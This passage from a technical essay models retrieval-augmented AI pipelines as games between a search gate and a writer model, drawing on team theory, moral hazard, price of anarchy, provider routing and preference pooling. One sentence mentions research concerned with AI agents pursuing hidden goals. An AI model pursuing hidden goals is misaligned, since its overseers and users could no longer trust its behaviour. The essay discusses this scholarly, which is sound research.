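Radner also found conditions under which a team can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates his theorem for *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes. Suppose the team is trying to minimize a convex, differentiable function of its members' decisions, and some technical conditions hold. If no member can then improve the result by slightly changing its own decision rule, the rules are the best possible for the whole team. Developers of a system that met these conditions could tune one part at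 a time and, if they reached a point where no single adjustment helped, know that no joint change would help either.

A convex cost corresponds to a payoff with no valleys, but the payoff $V(p,q)$ has one. If the shares of searching and checking rise together from zero, the payoff falls from 0.50 to about 0.47, when both shares are near 28%, and then climbs to 0.70. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and small adjustments that start from neither searching nor checking lead back there. A real gate and writer also aren't a static team, because the gate's action determines what the writer reads.

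### Moral hazard in teams

The private-cost game is closer to the problem in Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border's notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), set out the argument. Two or more people each choose how much effort to put in. More effort by anyone raises the team's output, and each person bears the cost of their own effort. Nobody can observe another person's effort, so pay can depend only on total output. The members divide all the output among themselves. Under these assumptions, no way of dividing the output makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

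The reason is easiest to see when each person's pay changes smoothly with output. Let $x$ be total output, $a_i$ person $i$'s effort, $v_i$ the cost of that effort, and $s_i(x)$ the person's pay. Efficiency requires each person to work until the last unit of effort adds as much output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

But a person who cares about their own pay will stop when

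$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that each person receives all of any extra output. If the members share exactly the total output, the values of $s_i'(x)$ add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 when there are two or more members. Border calls this a "fake proof" because a pay rule could have sudden jumps, and then gives a proof that covers those rules too.

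The private-cost game shows how the full proof works. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 and the parts split the money equally, which gives each the payoffs in the table. Together they earn an average of 1.8 per question if both act and 1.2 if one stops. Deterring a part from stopping requires its income to fall by at least 0.4, the cost it avoids. Revenue is the same whichever part stops, so both incomes would have to fall by that much, or at least 0.8 in total. But revenue falls by only 0.6, so no rule that pays out exactly what the system earns can deter both parts.

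The theorem also assumes that effort can be adjusted in small steps. With only two actions, a balanced rule sometimes works. If acting cost 0.25 instead of 0.4, an equal split would be enough, because a part that stopped acting would lose 0.3 of income and save only 0.25.

Border's remedy is to stop paying all of the revenue to the team. For example, each part could receive 0.5 per question if accuracy over a large batch reaches 0.9, and nothing otherwise. If both parts act, each keeps 0.1 after its costs, and if one stops, it gets 0. Both acting is now an equilibrium, with 0.8 of the revenue left for someone outside the team. But neither acting is also an equilibrium, since a part that acts alone pays 0.4 and earns no bonus. The bonus therefore turns the private-cost problem into a coordination problem like the one in the shared-goal game. Contract-theory lecture notes titled *moral hazard*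 list multiple equilibria as a general problem with such bonuses.

Holmström's result is less of an obstacle when one developer controls both components because, unlike money, a training score can be given in full to each part. If each part received the full value of 2 for a correct answer, acting would add 0.6 to its payoff and subtract 0.4, so both would act. The result is more relevant when two companies supply the parts and split a fee, and their attitudes to risk then matter too. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that contracts like Border's don't generally produce efficient effort when the team members dislike risk. Among contracts that pay out everything, he found that the one that works in the widest range of cases punishes all but one member after a bad result.

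### An adviser who decides what to find out

A gate also resembles an adviser who decides what to look into and passes the findings to a decision-maker. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies an organisation with this structure. Each manager runs a separate unit and chooses what to observe about its conditions, what to report to the head of the organisation and what to do. After receiving the reports, the head makes a decision that affects all the units. The units' conditions are independent of each other, and a unit's profit depends only on its own manager and the head.

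A manager whose pay depends only on their own unit's profit can gain by sending the organisation's head a false report, for example to get more resources. Groves found pay rules that remove this incentive, so that each manager's best choices are also best for the organisation. The rules make each manager's pay also reflect how their report affects the other units. The head needs only the reports and doesn't need to know how accurate they are.

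Groves also discusses two more familiar schemes, both similar to methods of training search gates. One pays an employee a fixed wage for the right decision and nothing for a wrong one, which works only if the head knows what the right decision was. Kim's paired runs with and without search are meant to provide this information for a gate, but the labels hold only for the writer that produced them. In the shared-goal game, a writer that never checks is right more often without search, so the labels would tend to reward the gate for not searching. That is the best response to the current writer, but it would keep the system in the worse equilibrium.

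The other scheme gives every employee a share of the organisation's payoff. It requires much less information, but it doesn't distinguish people who chose well from people who chose badly. Groves notes that any positive share is enough in theory, and that the shares needn't add up to any particular total, since one can treat them as "success indicators" instead of money. This is why Holmström's constraint needn't apply to training scores.

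Any positive share is enough only because the employees have no private costs. Suppose the adviser incurs a private cost $c$ to find something out, the information raises the organisation's expected payoff by $g$, and the adviser receives a share $\alpha$. The adviser will investigate only if $\alpha g > c$. In the private-cost game, $g$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.4, so $\alpha$ must exceed about 1.33. Whether a search gate searches at all therefore depends on the size of the reward for a correct answer relative to the penalty for searching.

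*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example of what an employer can gain by paying for results. A gold miner's effort is costly to the miner, and the employer can't see it. Hard work raises the chance of a good find, worth $2,000, from one third to two thirds. Otherwise the find is worth $500. With a fixed wage the miner doesn't work hard, so the employer pays nothing and expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find is just large enough in this example to make the miner work hard, and the employer then expects about $1,433 after paying it. The same calculation works for an adviser whose research makes a useful finding more likely. Rauba and colleagues mainly worry about AI agents that pursue hidden goals, but a gate without such goals can also search too little if its score penalizes searching too heavily.

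### Language models with a shared payoff

If a common payoff were enough for language models to work well together, a team of them should do about as well as a single model with the same information. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, it identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right decision.

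They then ran each problem under three conditions. In the first, a single model received all the facts and decided. In the second, each fact went to a different participant, and a coordinator chose whom to question and made the final decision. In the third, participants received source documents and had to find their facts before reporting them. All members had the same payoff, which depended only on the final decision.

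Across eight models, dividing the facts among participants lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points (the *communication gap*), and having to find the facts in documents lowered it by a further 19.9 points (the *retrieval gap*). The communication gap may be slightly too high because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts in front of it, which favours the single-model condition.

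These losses can't come from conflicting payoffs, but they don't prove that the teams were stuck in a bad equilibrium either. Some of the loss came from limits on message length. In a test with GPT-5.5 on two of the legal collections, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Such limits can make a team fail even when every member follows the best available rule.

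Other results look more like the games. When the same Qwen3 model filled every role, having participants take turns worked better than having them all respond at once. When GPT-5.5 replaced only the final decision-maker, responding at once worked best. The best way to supply information therefore depended on the model using it, just as a gate's best response depends on the writer.

Extra text could also sharply lower a team's success rate. In one test with tax problems, some participants had none of the needed facts. Giving them source documents cut the team's success rate from 69.7% to 22.5%, even though the participants with the facts received the same material as before. Park and colleagues then removed the messages from the participants without facts and kept the other messages unchanged, and the success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. The decision-maker had the right evidence but couldn't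 ignore the rest. This is a more extreme version of the shared-goal game's search without a check, though the test doesn't show whether the length of the extra messages or their content caused the drop.

Unlike a search gate, TeamGym's participants start with their documents, so none of them decides whether to retrieve anything, and retrieval carries no penalty. The results show that a shared payoff doesn't guarantee good teamwork, but they can't show how often a gate would choose wrongly.

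### Why testing each part separately isn't enough

*The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (Salahshour, 2026) studies a simpler team whose members also share a goal. Two classifiers see different parts of an object, such as the top and bottom halves of a handwritten digit. Each sends a message of a few bits to a receiver, which has to identify the object. The paper measures two gains. The *coordination gain* is the accuracy added by designing the two message codes together instead of separately. The *cooperation gain* is the team's advantage over a single sender with the same total number of bits.

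On three sets of digits, with two bits per sender, the coordination gain averaged between 18.07 and 22.68 points. It arises because separately designed codes tend to make the same distinctions. Even a simple advance agreement, with one sender reporting the digit's row in a grid and the other its column, recovered about half of the gain. But a large coordination gain often came with no cooperation gain, and several well-coordinated teams did worse than their better member alone. The corresponding question for a gate and a writer is whether search with a well-matched writer beats the best system that uses only stored knowledge.

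Tests of the individual members can't answer that question, as an exactly solvable model in the paper shows. Two senders have to answer a yes-or-no question with two bits between them. Both see the same cue, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. Each also sees a private bit that is useless on its own, like the toss of a coin. With probability $\rho$, the two private bits are linked, so that they match when the cue is right and differ when it is wrong. Otherwise they are unrelated. The most that any team can gain over a single sender is

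$$G = \frac{1}{2}\max\{0,\ \rho - (1 - 2\epsilon)\}$$

A single sender can only report the cue, so its accuracy is $1-\epsilon$. A team can combine the cue with both private bits, reversing the cue when the bits differ. This rule is always right when the bits are linked and right half the time when they aren't, so its accuracy is $\rho + (1-\rho)/2$. Subtracting $1-\epsilon$ gives the formula, which takes the maximum with zero because the team can ignore the private bits.

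If the cue is wrong 10% of the time, either sender alone is right 90% of the time, whatever the value of $\rho$. A team gains nothing when $\rho$ is 0.8 or less, gains 5 points when it is 0.9, and makes no mistakes when it is 1. Testing either sender alone can't distinguish these cases. The same could be true of a gate and a writer, since a search engine and a writer that each score well may or may not correct each other's errors.

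In practice, the parts should be tested together, but that can take a lot of data. In the case with a 5-point advantage, the receiver needed only 32 examples to learn to combine the messages almost perfectly. But when a statistical test had to confirm the advantage before the team could be used, the team passed only 5.86% of the time with 32 examples and 90.49% of the time with 512.

Results on real data were similar. In a task that involved sorting short texts into 219 topics, Salahshour used separate measurements of the senders to predict which teams would beat a single sender. The 64 teams chosen this way had an average predicted gain of 1.69 points, but all of them did worse than the single sender, by 6.18 points on average. In a related test, the senders transmitted their full answers, and the team was right 75.31% of the time, compared with 87.56% for the better sender alone. The receiver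 could have matched the better sender by ignoring the other one, but it hadn't learned to do so from the examples it had.

These senders were mostly small classifiers built on fixed models, they sent their messages at the same time, and none of them decided whether to search. The solvable model is still useful because it shows, regardless of those details, that two pairs of parts can look identical when the parts are tested separately but differ completely in how well they work together.

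### Do frozen components play games?

One might object that a deployed gate's parameters are frozen, so it makes the same choices even after a developer replaces the writer. A Nash equilibrium is supposed to be stable because players would change their actions if they could do better, but a frozen gate can't change how it chooses.

The usual reply is that the gate and the writer respond to each other before deployment. A developer who tunes a gate for a particular writer is searching for a best response to that writer, and so is a training algorithm that raises the gate's score while the writer stays fixed. Retraining the writer later to suit the gate is the writer's response. Park and colleagues did something close to this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They first trained the participants while the coordinator stayed fixed, which raised the score on contract problems from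 12.1% to 16.8%. Training the coordinator to work with the new participants then raised it to 23.3%.

Training both at once reached 22.4%, but with quite different behaviour. When the two were trained in turn, the coordinator wrote questions averaging 48 words, usually copied the original problem into the first one, and questioned every participant in only 67% of cases. The jointly trained coordinator wrote questions averaging 12.5 words, never copied the problem into the first one, and questioned everyone every time. Such different behaviour with nearly the same score is what one would expect from a game with several equilibria. But each result comes from a single training run, and neither method clearly improved decisions on a second set of contracts.

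A player in the game can adapt while its model stays fixed. Salahshour kept the classifiers frozen and adjusted only the codes that turned their outputs into messages. *The Consensus Game* needs no training, because its algorithm adjusts the two roles' scores for each answer and leaves the model unchanged. Hao and colleagues describe LLM-Nash, a framework that treats the choice of prompt as the strategy. A developer who can't retrain a commercial writer model can still rewrite its instructions, and earlier sections showed how much instructions can change a writer's behaviour.

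This reply is only partly convincing, because tuning may never finish. A developer may tune the gate once and then replace the writer every few months, so many joint failures are probably not equilibria. For example, the gate that keeps skipping searches after a switch to a cheaper writer has a positive deviation gain, and retuning it alone would fix much of the problem.

Developers can diagnose a system by retuning each part while the other stays fixed. If the system's score improves, one part was out of date. If neither change helps but changing both together does, the system was in the same position as the players in the shared-goal game. If the joint change helps but later tuning of the separate parts undoes it, the parts are probably penalized for different things, and the developer needs to change what each part is scored on.

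When one model plays both roles, training changes searching and checking together, but that isn't always enough to escape a bad equilibrium. In the shared-goal game, a model that neither searches nor checks scores lower if it does slightly more of either or both, so training in small steps keeps it there. Something like this may explain why a model that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch with their confidence reward failed to learn to search effectively, although they didn't test this.

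Another difficulty is that language models don't always act on the payoffs they are given. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents with the option to cooperate did not just maximise their own payoffs, and that they considered the other agents' payoffs in their written reasoning. The paper models this with a parameter $\theta$ that shifts weight from an agent's own payoff to the total for all agents. Similar agents tended towards the choice that was best for the group, while very unequal agents settled on a different one.

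This could change the result of the private-cost game. Acting lowers a part's own payoff by 0.1 but raises the total by 0.2. If a part puts weight $1-\theta$ on its own payoff and $\theta$ on the total, it will act whenever $\theta$ is above one third, and both parts may then cooperate despite their private costs. But the gate would have to reason about the writer's payoff. A small question classifier cannot do that, and a search agent trained only on its own score may have little incentive to.

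## Measuring who loses: welfare for users, providers and the two parts

The games in the previous section scored each outcome by what the gate and the writer received. The outcome also matters to the user, who wants a correct answer without a long wait, and to the company that runs the system, which has to cover its costs. *Welfare* is a stated measure of how good an outcome is for a named set of parties, so the same outcome can have high welfare for one set and low for another.

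This example uses the gate from the first section that scores highest with no search, and the writer that scores highest after three. The table lists invented payoffs for both. It is also based on the assumptions that the system answers correctly 50% of the time without a search, 75% with one and 80% with three, and that waiting for each search reduces the user's payoff by 0.05.

| Searches | Gate | Writer | Sum of the two | Square root of the product | User |
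|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Searching once is best for the user, but neither part would choose it. To call this a failure, we have to decide whose welfare counts and how to combine the welfare of different parties.

### Comparing outcomes

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In the private-cost game, moving from neither part acting to both acting is a Pareto improvement, because each part's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the user gains too. The test is attractive because it doesn't require weighing one party's gain against another's loss, but for the same reason it often can't rank two outcomes. In the table, every move from one row to another makes either the gate or the writer worse off.

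*Summed welfare* adds up the parties' payoffs. For the two parts in the table, the sum is highest with no search, which is the user's worst outcome. The *product rule* multiplies the payoffs, usually taking a root to keep the result on the original scale. The result is highest with one search, because a low payoff for either part lowers the product.

Both rules depend on the scale of the payoffs, and training scores have no natural unit. Halving all the gate's payoffs wouldn't change which option gives it the highest payoff, but the sums would become 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, so three searches would look best. The product rule would still rank the options the same way, because every product would halve. But it does depend on the zero point. Adding 1 to the gate's payoff in every row would make the products 0.60, 0.96 and 0.99, and three searches would again look best. Neither change affects the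 user. A developer who wants to know whether a system serves its users should therefore measure accuracy, time and money directly, and not add up the scores used to train the parts.

### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* measures how much a group can lose when each player looks after its own payoff. It is the highest possible total welfare divided by the total welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means every Nash equilibrium achieves the highest possible total welfare.

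The *price of anarchy* is the value of the best outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. It is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 in the shared-goal game and 1.0/0.6, or about 1.67, in the private-cost game, which has only one equilibrium. The *price of stability* divides by the best equilibrium instead, and is 1 in the first game and about 1.67 in the second. Moving the parts to a better equilibrium is enough only if the price of stability is 1. Otherwise, someone has to change the payoffs.

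These ratios also depend on how payoffs are counted. Adding 1 to every payoff in the shared-goal game changes nobody's best choice, but it lowers the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.13. Counting only accuracy, as a user who bears none of the costs might, raises the ratio to 1.8 in the shared-goal game and to 3 in the private-cost game. If a correct answer in the private-cost game is worth 1 in total, instead of 1 to each part, the ratio falls to 1 because the best outcome is then for neither part to act.

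The price of anarchy also excludes outcomes that aren't equilibria. If a developer pairs a gate that always searches with a writer that never checks, the shared-goal payoff is 0.35, half the maximum. That loss is larger than in either equilibrium.

### When the provider's cheapest choice costs the user

A provider that controls both parts can remove every conflict between them and still serve its users badly. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a provider decides which of two models handles a user's task. The standard model is cheaper and faster, but the reasoning model succeeds more often.

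The provider moves first, choosing which model, $i$, gets the task first. If it starts with the standard model, it also chooses $s$, the probability of passing the task to the reasoning model after a failure. The user sees this policy and chooses $q$, the probability of giving up after each failed attempt. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds.

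On each attempt, model $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, costs the provider $c_i$ and costs the user $t_i$ in delay. A completed task is worth $V$ to the user. If the user gives up, the provider suffers a penalty $P$, which represents the risk of a cancelled subscription. Users pay a flat fee, so waiting is their only cost per attempt. The user's utility and the provider's cost are

$$U_i(s,q) = V S_i - L_i \qquad\qquad J_i(s,q) = C_i + P(1 - S_i)$$

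where $S_i$ is the chance that the user eventually gets the task done, $L_i$ the expected total delay and $C_i$ the expected total computing cost. All three depend on $s$ and $q$. The user maximises $U$ and the provider minimises $J$.

The *misalignment gap* is the amount of utility that the user loses because the provider minimises its own cost:

$$\Delta_U = \max_{i,s}\, U_i\big(s, q^*(i,s)\big) - U_{i^*}\big(s^*, q^*(i^*,s^*)\big)$$

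Here $q^*$ is the user's best response to a policy, and $(i^*, s^*)$ is the provider's cheapest policy once it takes that response into account. The first term is the most the user could get from any policy, and the second is what the user actually gets.

Whether the gap is zero depends largely on $Vp_i - t_i$, the user's net value from one attempt. If this is positive for both models, the user keeps trying until the task is done, which takes $1/p_i$ attempts on average with model $i$. On average, the provider then pays $c_i/p_i$ and the user waits $t_i/p_i$. The gap is zero when the model that costs less per success also takes less time per success.

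Suppose, with invented numbers, that $V = 1$ and that the models have these properties:

| | Success | Cost | Delay | Cost per success | Delay per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The provider chooses the standard model and saves 0.10 per task. The user gets 0.60 instead of 0.70, so the gap is also 0.10.

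If a single attempt has negative net value for the user whichever model is used, the user leaves after the first failure. In that case, the provider uses the reasoning model only if the penalty $P$ exceeds $(c_2 - c_1)/(p_2 - p_1)$, the reasoning model's extra cost per extra success. The gap is zero if the provider's choice is also the less bad one for the user. If only one model has positive net value, the gap is zero only when the provider sends the task straight to that model and never passes it to the other.

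A provider can also keep a user without giving them much. Suppose the standard model succeeds 30% of the time with a delay of 0.35, and the reasoning model 80% of the time with a delay of 0.40. One attempt is worth −0.05 with the first and +0.40 with the second. With costs of 0.05 and 0.20 and a penalty above about 0.19, the provider's cheapest option under Mahmood's formulas is to start with the standard model and pass about 9% of failures to the reasoning model, which is just often enough to stop the user from leaving. The user's expected utility is −0.05, compared with 0.50 from going straight to the reasoning model. The user would do better not to ask at all, but Mahmood's model doesn't include that option.

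### When slowing the service pays

The provider may even gain by making its models slower. After a failed attempt with a patient user, the provider expects to spend another $c_i/p_i$ before the task is done. If losing the user costs less than that, the provider would prefer the user to give up. Mahmood proves that when $P$ is no higher than the smaller of $c_1/p_1$ and $c_2/p_2$, the provider can raise both delays above $Vp_i$ without increasing its costs, and doing so usually reduces those costs.

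In the first example, the smaller cost per success is 0.10. Let the penalty $P$ be 0.06. At normal speed, the provider pays 0.10 per task and users always finish. If the provider slows both models until users quit after one failure, it pays 0.05 for the attempt and an average of 0.03 in penalties, for a total of 0.08. This saves the provider 0.02 per task, but half the tasks now fail and the user's utility falls from 0.60 to about zero.

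Slowing the service works as a hidden price increase for a company that can't raise its subscription fee. The company no longer profits from it once $P$ is above 0.10, so users who readily cancel protect themselves. Mahmood also suggests that providers offer guarantees or let users choose the model. These results are theoretical, and the paper gives no evidence that any provider slows its service for this reason.

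### What carries over to a search decision

The paper doesn't discuss search, so applying it to a search gate extends it. Answering from stored knowledge would replace the standard model, and answering with search would replace the reasoning model. Much of the structure fits, because a search usually costs the provider more and makes the user wait longer, many users pay a flat fee, and the provider sets the gate's policy before the user arrives. The formula for the gap depends only on the user's utility under each policy, so it works for any gate.

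The assumption that the slower option succeeds more often doesn't always hold. Writer B in the earlier example did worse with search than without it. For that writer, skipping the search is cheaper, faster and more accurate, so the provider and the user want the same thing.

Repeated attempts are also unlikely to be independent, although the model assumes they are. Asking again often produces the same mistake, and the same query tends to return the same passages. The expected number of attempts is then higher than $1/p_i$. For an unanswerable question, success would have to be defined as abstaining.

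The biggest difference is probably that Mahmood's user can tell when an attempt has failed. Someone trying to prove a theorem may notice a gap in the argument, but people often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer. If the users in the first example accept whatever answer they get, the provider pays for only one attempt and never suffers the penalty, so it skips the search. The user gets $0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$ instead of $0.80 - 0.24 = 0.56$, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.26. The gap could be larger still, because the calculation values a wrong answer at zero and acting on one could do harm.

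The user also has to know the provider's policy. An interface may show whether the system searched, but it rarely shows how likely the system was to search. Mahmood acknowledges that real users would have to form beliefs about this from experience. A user who overestimates how often the system searches might stay longer than the model predicts.

### Combining user and model welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, give the two sides of a conversation one joint score and train a model to raise it. If $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ the model's, the score is

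$$W = \sqrt{U L}$$

$U$ consists of answer quality (weight 0.5), a suitable response length (0.2) and short reasoning (0.3). $L$ consists of answer quality (0.4), response length (0.2), following a required format (0.2) and sound payoff reasoning (0.2). $L$ is in effect a list of what the model's developers want, and it leaves out most of what a provider would count as profit.

The square-root rule belongs to a family of formulas,

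$$W_\rho(U,L) = \big(\tfrac{1}{2}U^\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}L^\rho\big)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$, this is the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. As $\rho$ approaches 0, it becomes the square root of the product, and as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the welfare of whichever side is worse off. Zhu and colleagues chose the product because it treats both sides alike, rises whenever either side gains, and is zero if either side gets nothing.

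Their model writes out a table of payoffs before it responds. The user's question can be clear or vague, and the model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and also ask a question. None of these options involves a search.

The researchers used the product reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. For comparison, they also trained it on user welfare alone, model welfare alone and an equal mix of the two. The product reward produced the highest joint welfare on all four tests, by an average of 7.2% over the best alternative. Training directly on a score usually raises it, so the comparison with the model trained only on user welfare is more informative. Each table cell gives the result for the product-trained model first and the user-trained model second.

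| Test | Joint welfare | User welfare | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.500 / 0.438 | 0.417 / 0.378 | 0.498 / 0.455 |
| Writing | 0.590 / 0.558 | 0.465 / 0.472 | 0.762 / 0.662 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.731 / 0.606 | 0.656 / 0.735 | 0.923 / 0.900 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.714 / 0.550 | 0.622 / 0.751 | 0.980 / 0.725 |

The user-trained model gave users higher welfare on three of the four tests, though only barely on writing, while the product-trained model gave better answers on all four. Both can be true because half of user welfare depends on length and speed. On the last test, the user-trained model scored much higher on user welfare even though it offered a safe alternative for only 64% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the product-trained model.

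### Who chooses the weights

Putting enough weight on quality would reverse the ranking of those two models. If the answer scores in the table are the quality term in $U$, and the other two terms keep their relative weights, the models tie on the last test at a quality weight of about 0.67. At any higher weight, the product-trained model is better for users. The experiment can't determine the right weight, because that depends on what users want.

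Zhu and colleagues fixed the weights before training, based partly on earlier research. To test how much the weights mattered, they changed individual ones by 0.1 and scored the resulting models against a baseline on Pareto efficiency. The chosen weights scored 58.2%, and the alternatives ranged from 52.1% to 59.0%. Some of these differences are probably noise, because two entries with identical weights for user welfare scored 59.0% and 56.9%. A stable score near the chosen weights is also no evidence that they match users' preferences.

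Human ratings provide a partial check. Three people rated responses from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.73 to a model trained only by imitation and 4.15 to the product-trained model. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with joint welfare. However, the study was small and the raters never saw the user-trained model, so it can't show whether people would prefer that model to the product-trained one.

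The researchers also counted Pareto improvements question by question. On the last test, the product-trained model was at least as good on both welfare measures, and better on one, for 252 of 298 questions. The reverse was true for six. These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages. To lead by 0.129 in average user welfare, the user-trained model would need an average lead of at least 0.83 on the other 46 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

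The rules used at different stages of the work don't quite match either. The training prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the model to choose the option with the highest sum of payoffs, while the reward uses their product. These two rules lead to different outcomes in the table of searches at the start of this section. The appendix also describes full marks for redirecting a harmful request to a safe topic and half marks for refusing it, but the printed instructions for the judge reverse these scores.

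Whoever controls the payoffs can also change them after training. Zhu and colleagues paused the model after it had written its payoff table, subtracted a penalty for tokens from the user's payoffs, and let it continue. In their example, it switched from asking for clarification to answering directly. A provider could adjust a search gate the same way when the price of searching changes, or to quietly favour itself. The researchers acknowledge this risk and argue that an explicit table makes such changes easier to audit, though that helps only if the provider lets outsiders see the table.

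### Pooling the preferences of two parts

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when the members of a group are better off for having joined it. They represent each member $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, in which a higher probability means that the member favours the outcome more. *Logarithmic pooling* combines the members into one distribution:

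$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1, and $Z$ normalizes the pooled probabilities so that they also sum to 1. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. *Linear pooling* instead takes the weighted average of the distributions, which allows no veto.

Let $W_i(o)$ be member $i$'s welfare from outcome $o$. The member benefits, or at least doesn't lose, if its expected welfare is no lower under the pooled distribution than under its own:

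$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[W_i] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[W_i]$$

Now let $Q_i(o) = P(o)/P_i(o)$, which is above 1 for outcomes that pooling makes more likely. The condition is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{P_i}(W_i, Q_i) \ge 0$$

The covariance equals the change in the member's expected welfare, because $\mathbb{E}_P[W_i]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[Q_i W_i]$ and the average of $Q_i$ under $P_i$ is 1. A member therefore gains when pooling shifts probability towards outcomes where its welfare is higher.

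Suppose a system can give a quick answer from stored knowledge, an answer after one search, or a long answer after several. The gate's probabilities for these outcomes are (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and the writer's are (0.05, 0.35, 0.60). With equal weights, the pooled probability of each outcome is proportional to the square root of the product of the two. These roots are about 0.173, 0.350 and 0.173, and dividing by their total gives about (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). One search is now the most likely outcome, although it has the highest probability in neither part's distribution.

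Suppose the gate's welfare from the three outcomes is (1, 0.5, 0) and the writer's is (0, 0.5, 1). On its own, each part has an expected welfare of $0.60 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.5 = 0.775$. Pooling lowers this to 0.50 for each. The covariance is −0.275 for both, so both lose welfare.

The user may gain even though the parts lose. If only the middle outcome is useful, pooling raises the chance of a useful answer from 35% to 50%. But if the middle outcome were a confident answer to an unanswerable question, pooling would make that answer more likely by the same 15 percentage points, and the parts' losses would be identical.

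### When every member can gain

In most of the paper's results, a member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that member assigns to it, $W_i(o) = \log P_i(o)$. Lee and colleagues chose this definition because language models are trained on log-probabilities. Under it, whether every member can gain depends on the number of outcomes and the pooling rule.

With two outcomes and two members that disagree, pooling can't help one without hurting the other, and it may hurt both. If member $i$ gives the first outcome a probability of $x_i$ and the pooled probability is $x$, its welfare changes by

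$$(x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

The pooled probability always lies between the members' own probabilities. Suppose the outcomes are answering and abstaining, and the two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to answering. With equal weights, the pooled probability of answering is about 0.79. The first member loses about 0.25 in welfare, because the group is less certain than that member of the outcome it prefers, and the second gains about 0.08. If one member favours answering and the other favours abstaining, both lose.

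With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two members each give probability 0.899 to the same outcome, 0.1 to a second choice of their own, and 0.001 to the other's second choice. Because each member gives the other's second choice so little weight, pooling nearly eliminates both second choices and raises the shared outcome to about 0.98. Each member's expected log-probability improves from −0.33 to −0.20.

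This example also shows that such a gain may do little for the user. The members gain because the group is more certain of the answer they already agreed on. If that answer is wrong, both members still gain, but the user is more likely to receive it.

Some groups can't achieve this with any choice of positive weights, and linear pooling never makes one member better off without making another worse off. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can be very bad for the rest. A member can also gain from joining a group while one of its own components loses. A company's question-answering product could therefore be better off in a larger system by this measure while its gate was worse off.

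Real pipelines act in sequence and need not pool this way. In the three-outcome example, a gate that always took its highest-ranked option would skip the search. The writer could then produce only the quick answer, which is the gate's first choice, so there would be no compromise. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues came closer to linear pooling, but it averaged over passages rather than over a gate and a writer.

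Logarithmic pooling fits models that add up scores from several components before turning them into probabilities. Lee and colleagues caution that the members in their mathematics need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network, so the method may not fit a single model that both decides whether to search and writes the answer.

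## Training the two parts: shared rewards and separate credit

A developer who can retrain both parts can stop them from working against each other by giving both the same score, based on the final answer. With this *shared reward*, neither part can gain at the other's expense.

A shared reward fixes the private-cost game. If each part receives the sum of the two payoffs, it gains 0.2 by acting instead of losing 0.1, so both parts act. The developer still has to choose the right total, because neither part would act if the shared reward counted a correct answer only once.

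A shared reward can't fix the shared-goal game, because the two parts already have the same payoff. They can still get stuck doing no searching or checking if training starts too close to that state.

### One score for three roles

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents MMOA-RAG, which trains three roles on one shared score. A query rewriter breaks the question into sub-questions, and a search engine fetches passages for each. A selector picks the useful passages from ten candidates, and a writer produces the answer. The search engine stays fixed, and a single Llama-3-8B-Instruct model plays the other three roles with a different prompt for each. The system always searches, so it has no search gate in the strict sense, but the rewriter decides how many searches to run.

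The reward for role $i$ is

$$R_i = F + P_i - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid o_i)}$$

$F$ is the F1 score of the final answer and is the same for all three roles. $P_i$ is a penalty for role $i$ alone. In the last term, $o_i$ is the role's input and $y_i$ is its output. The term discourages the model $\pi$ from drifting far from its starting version $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

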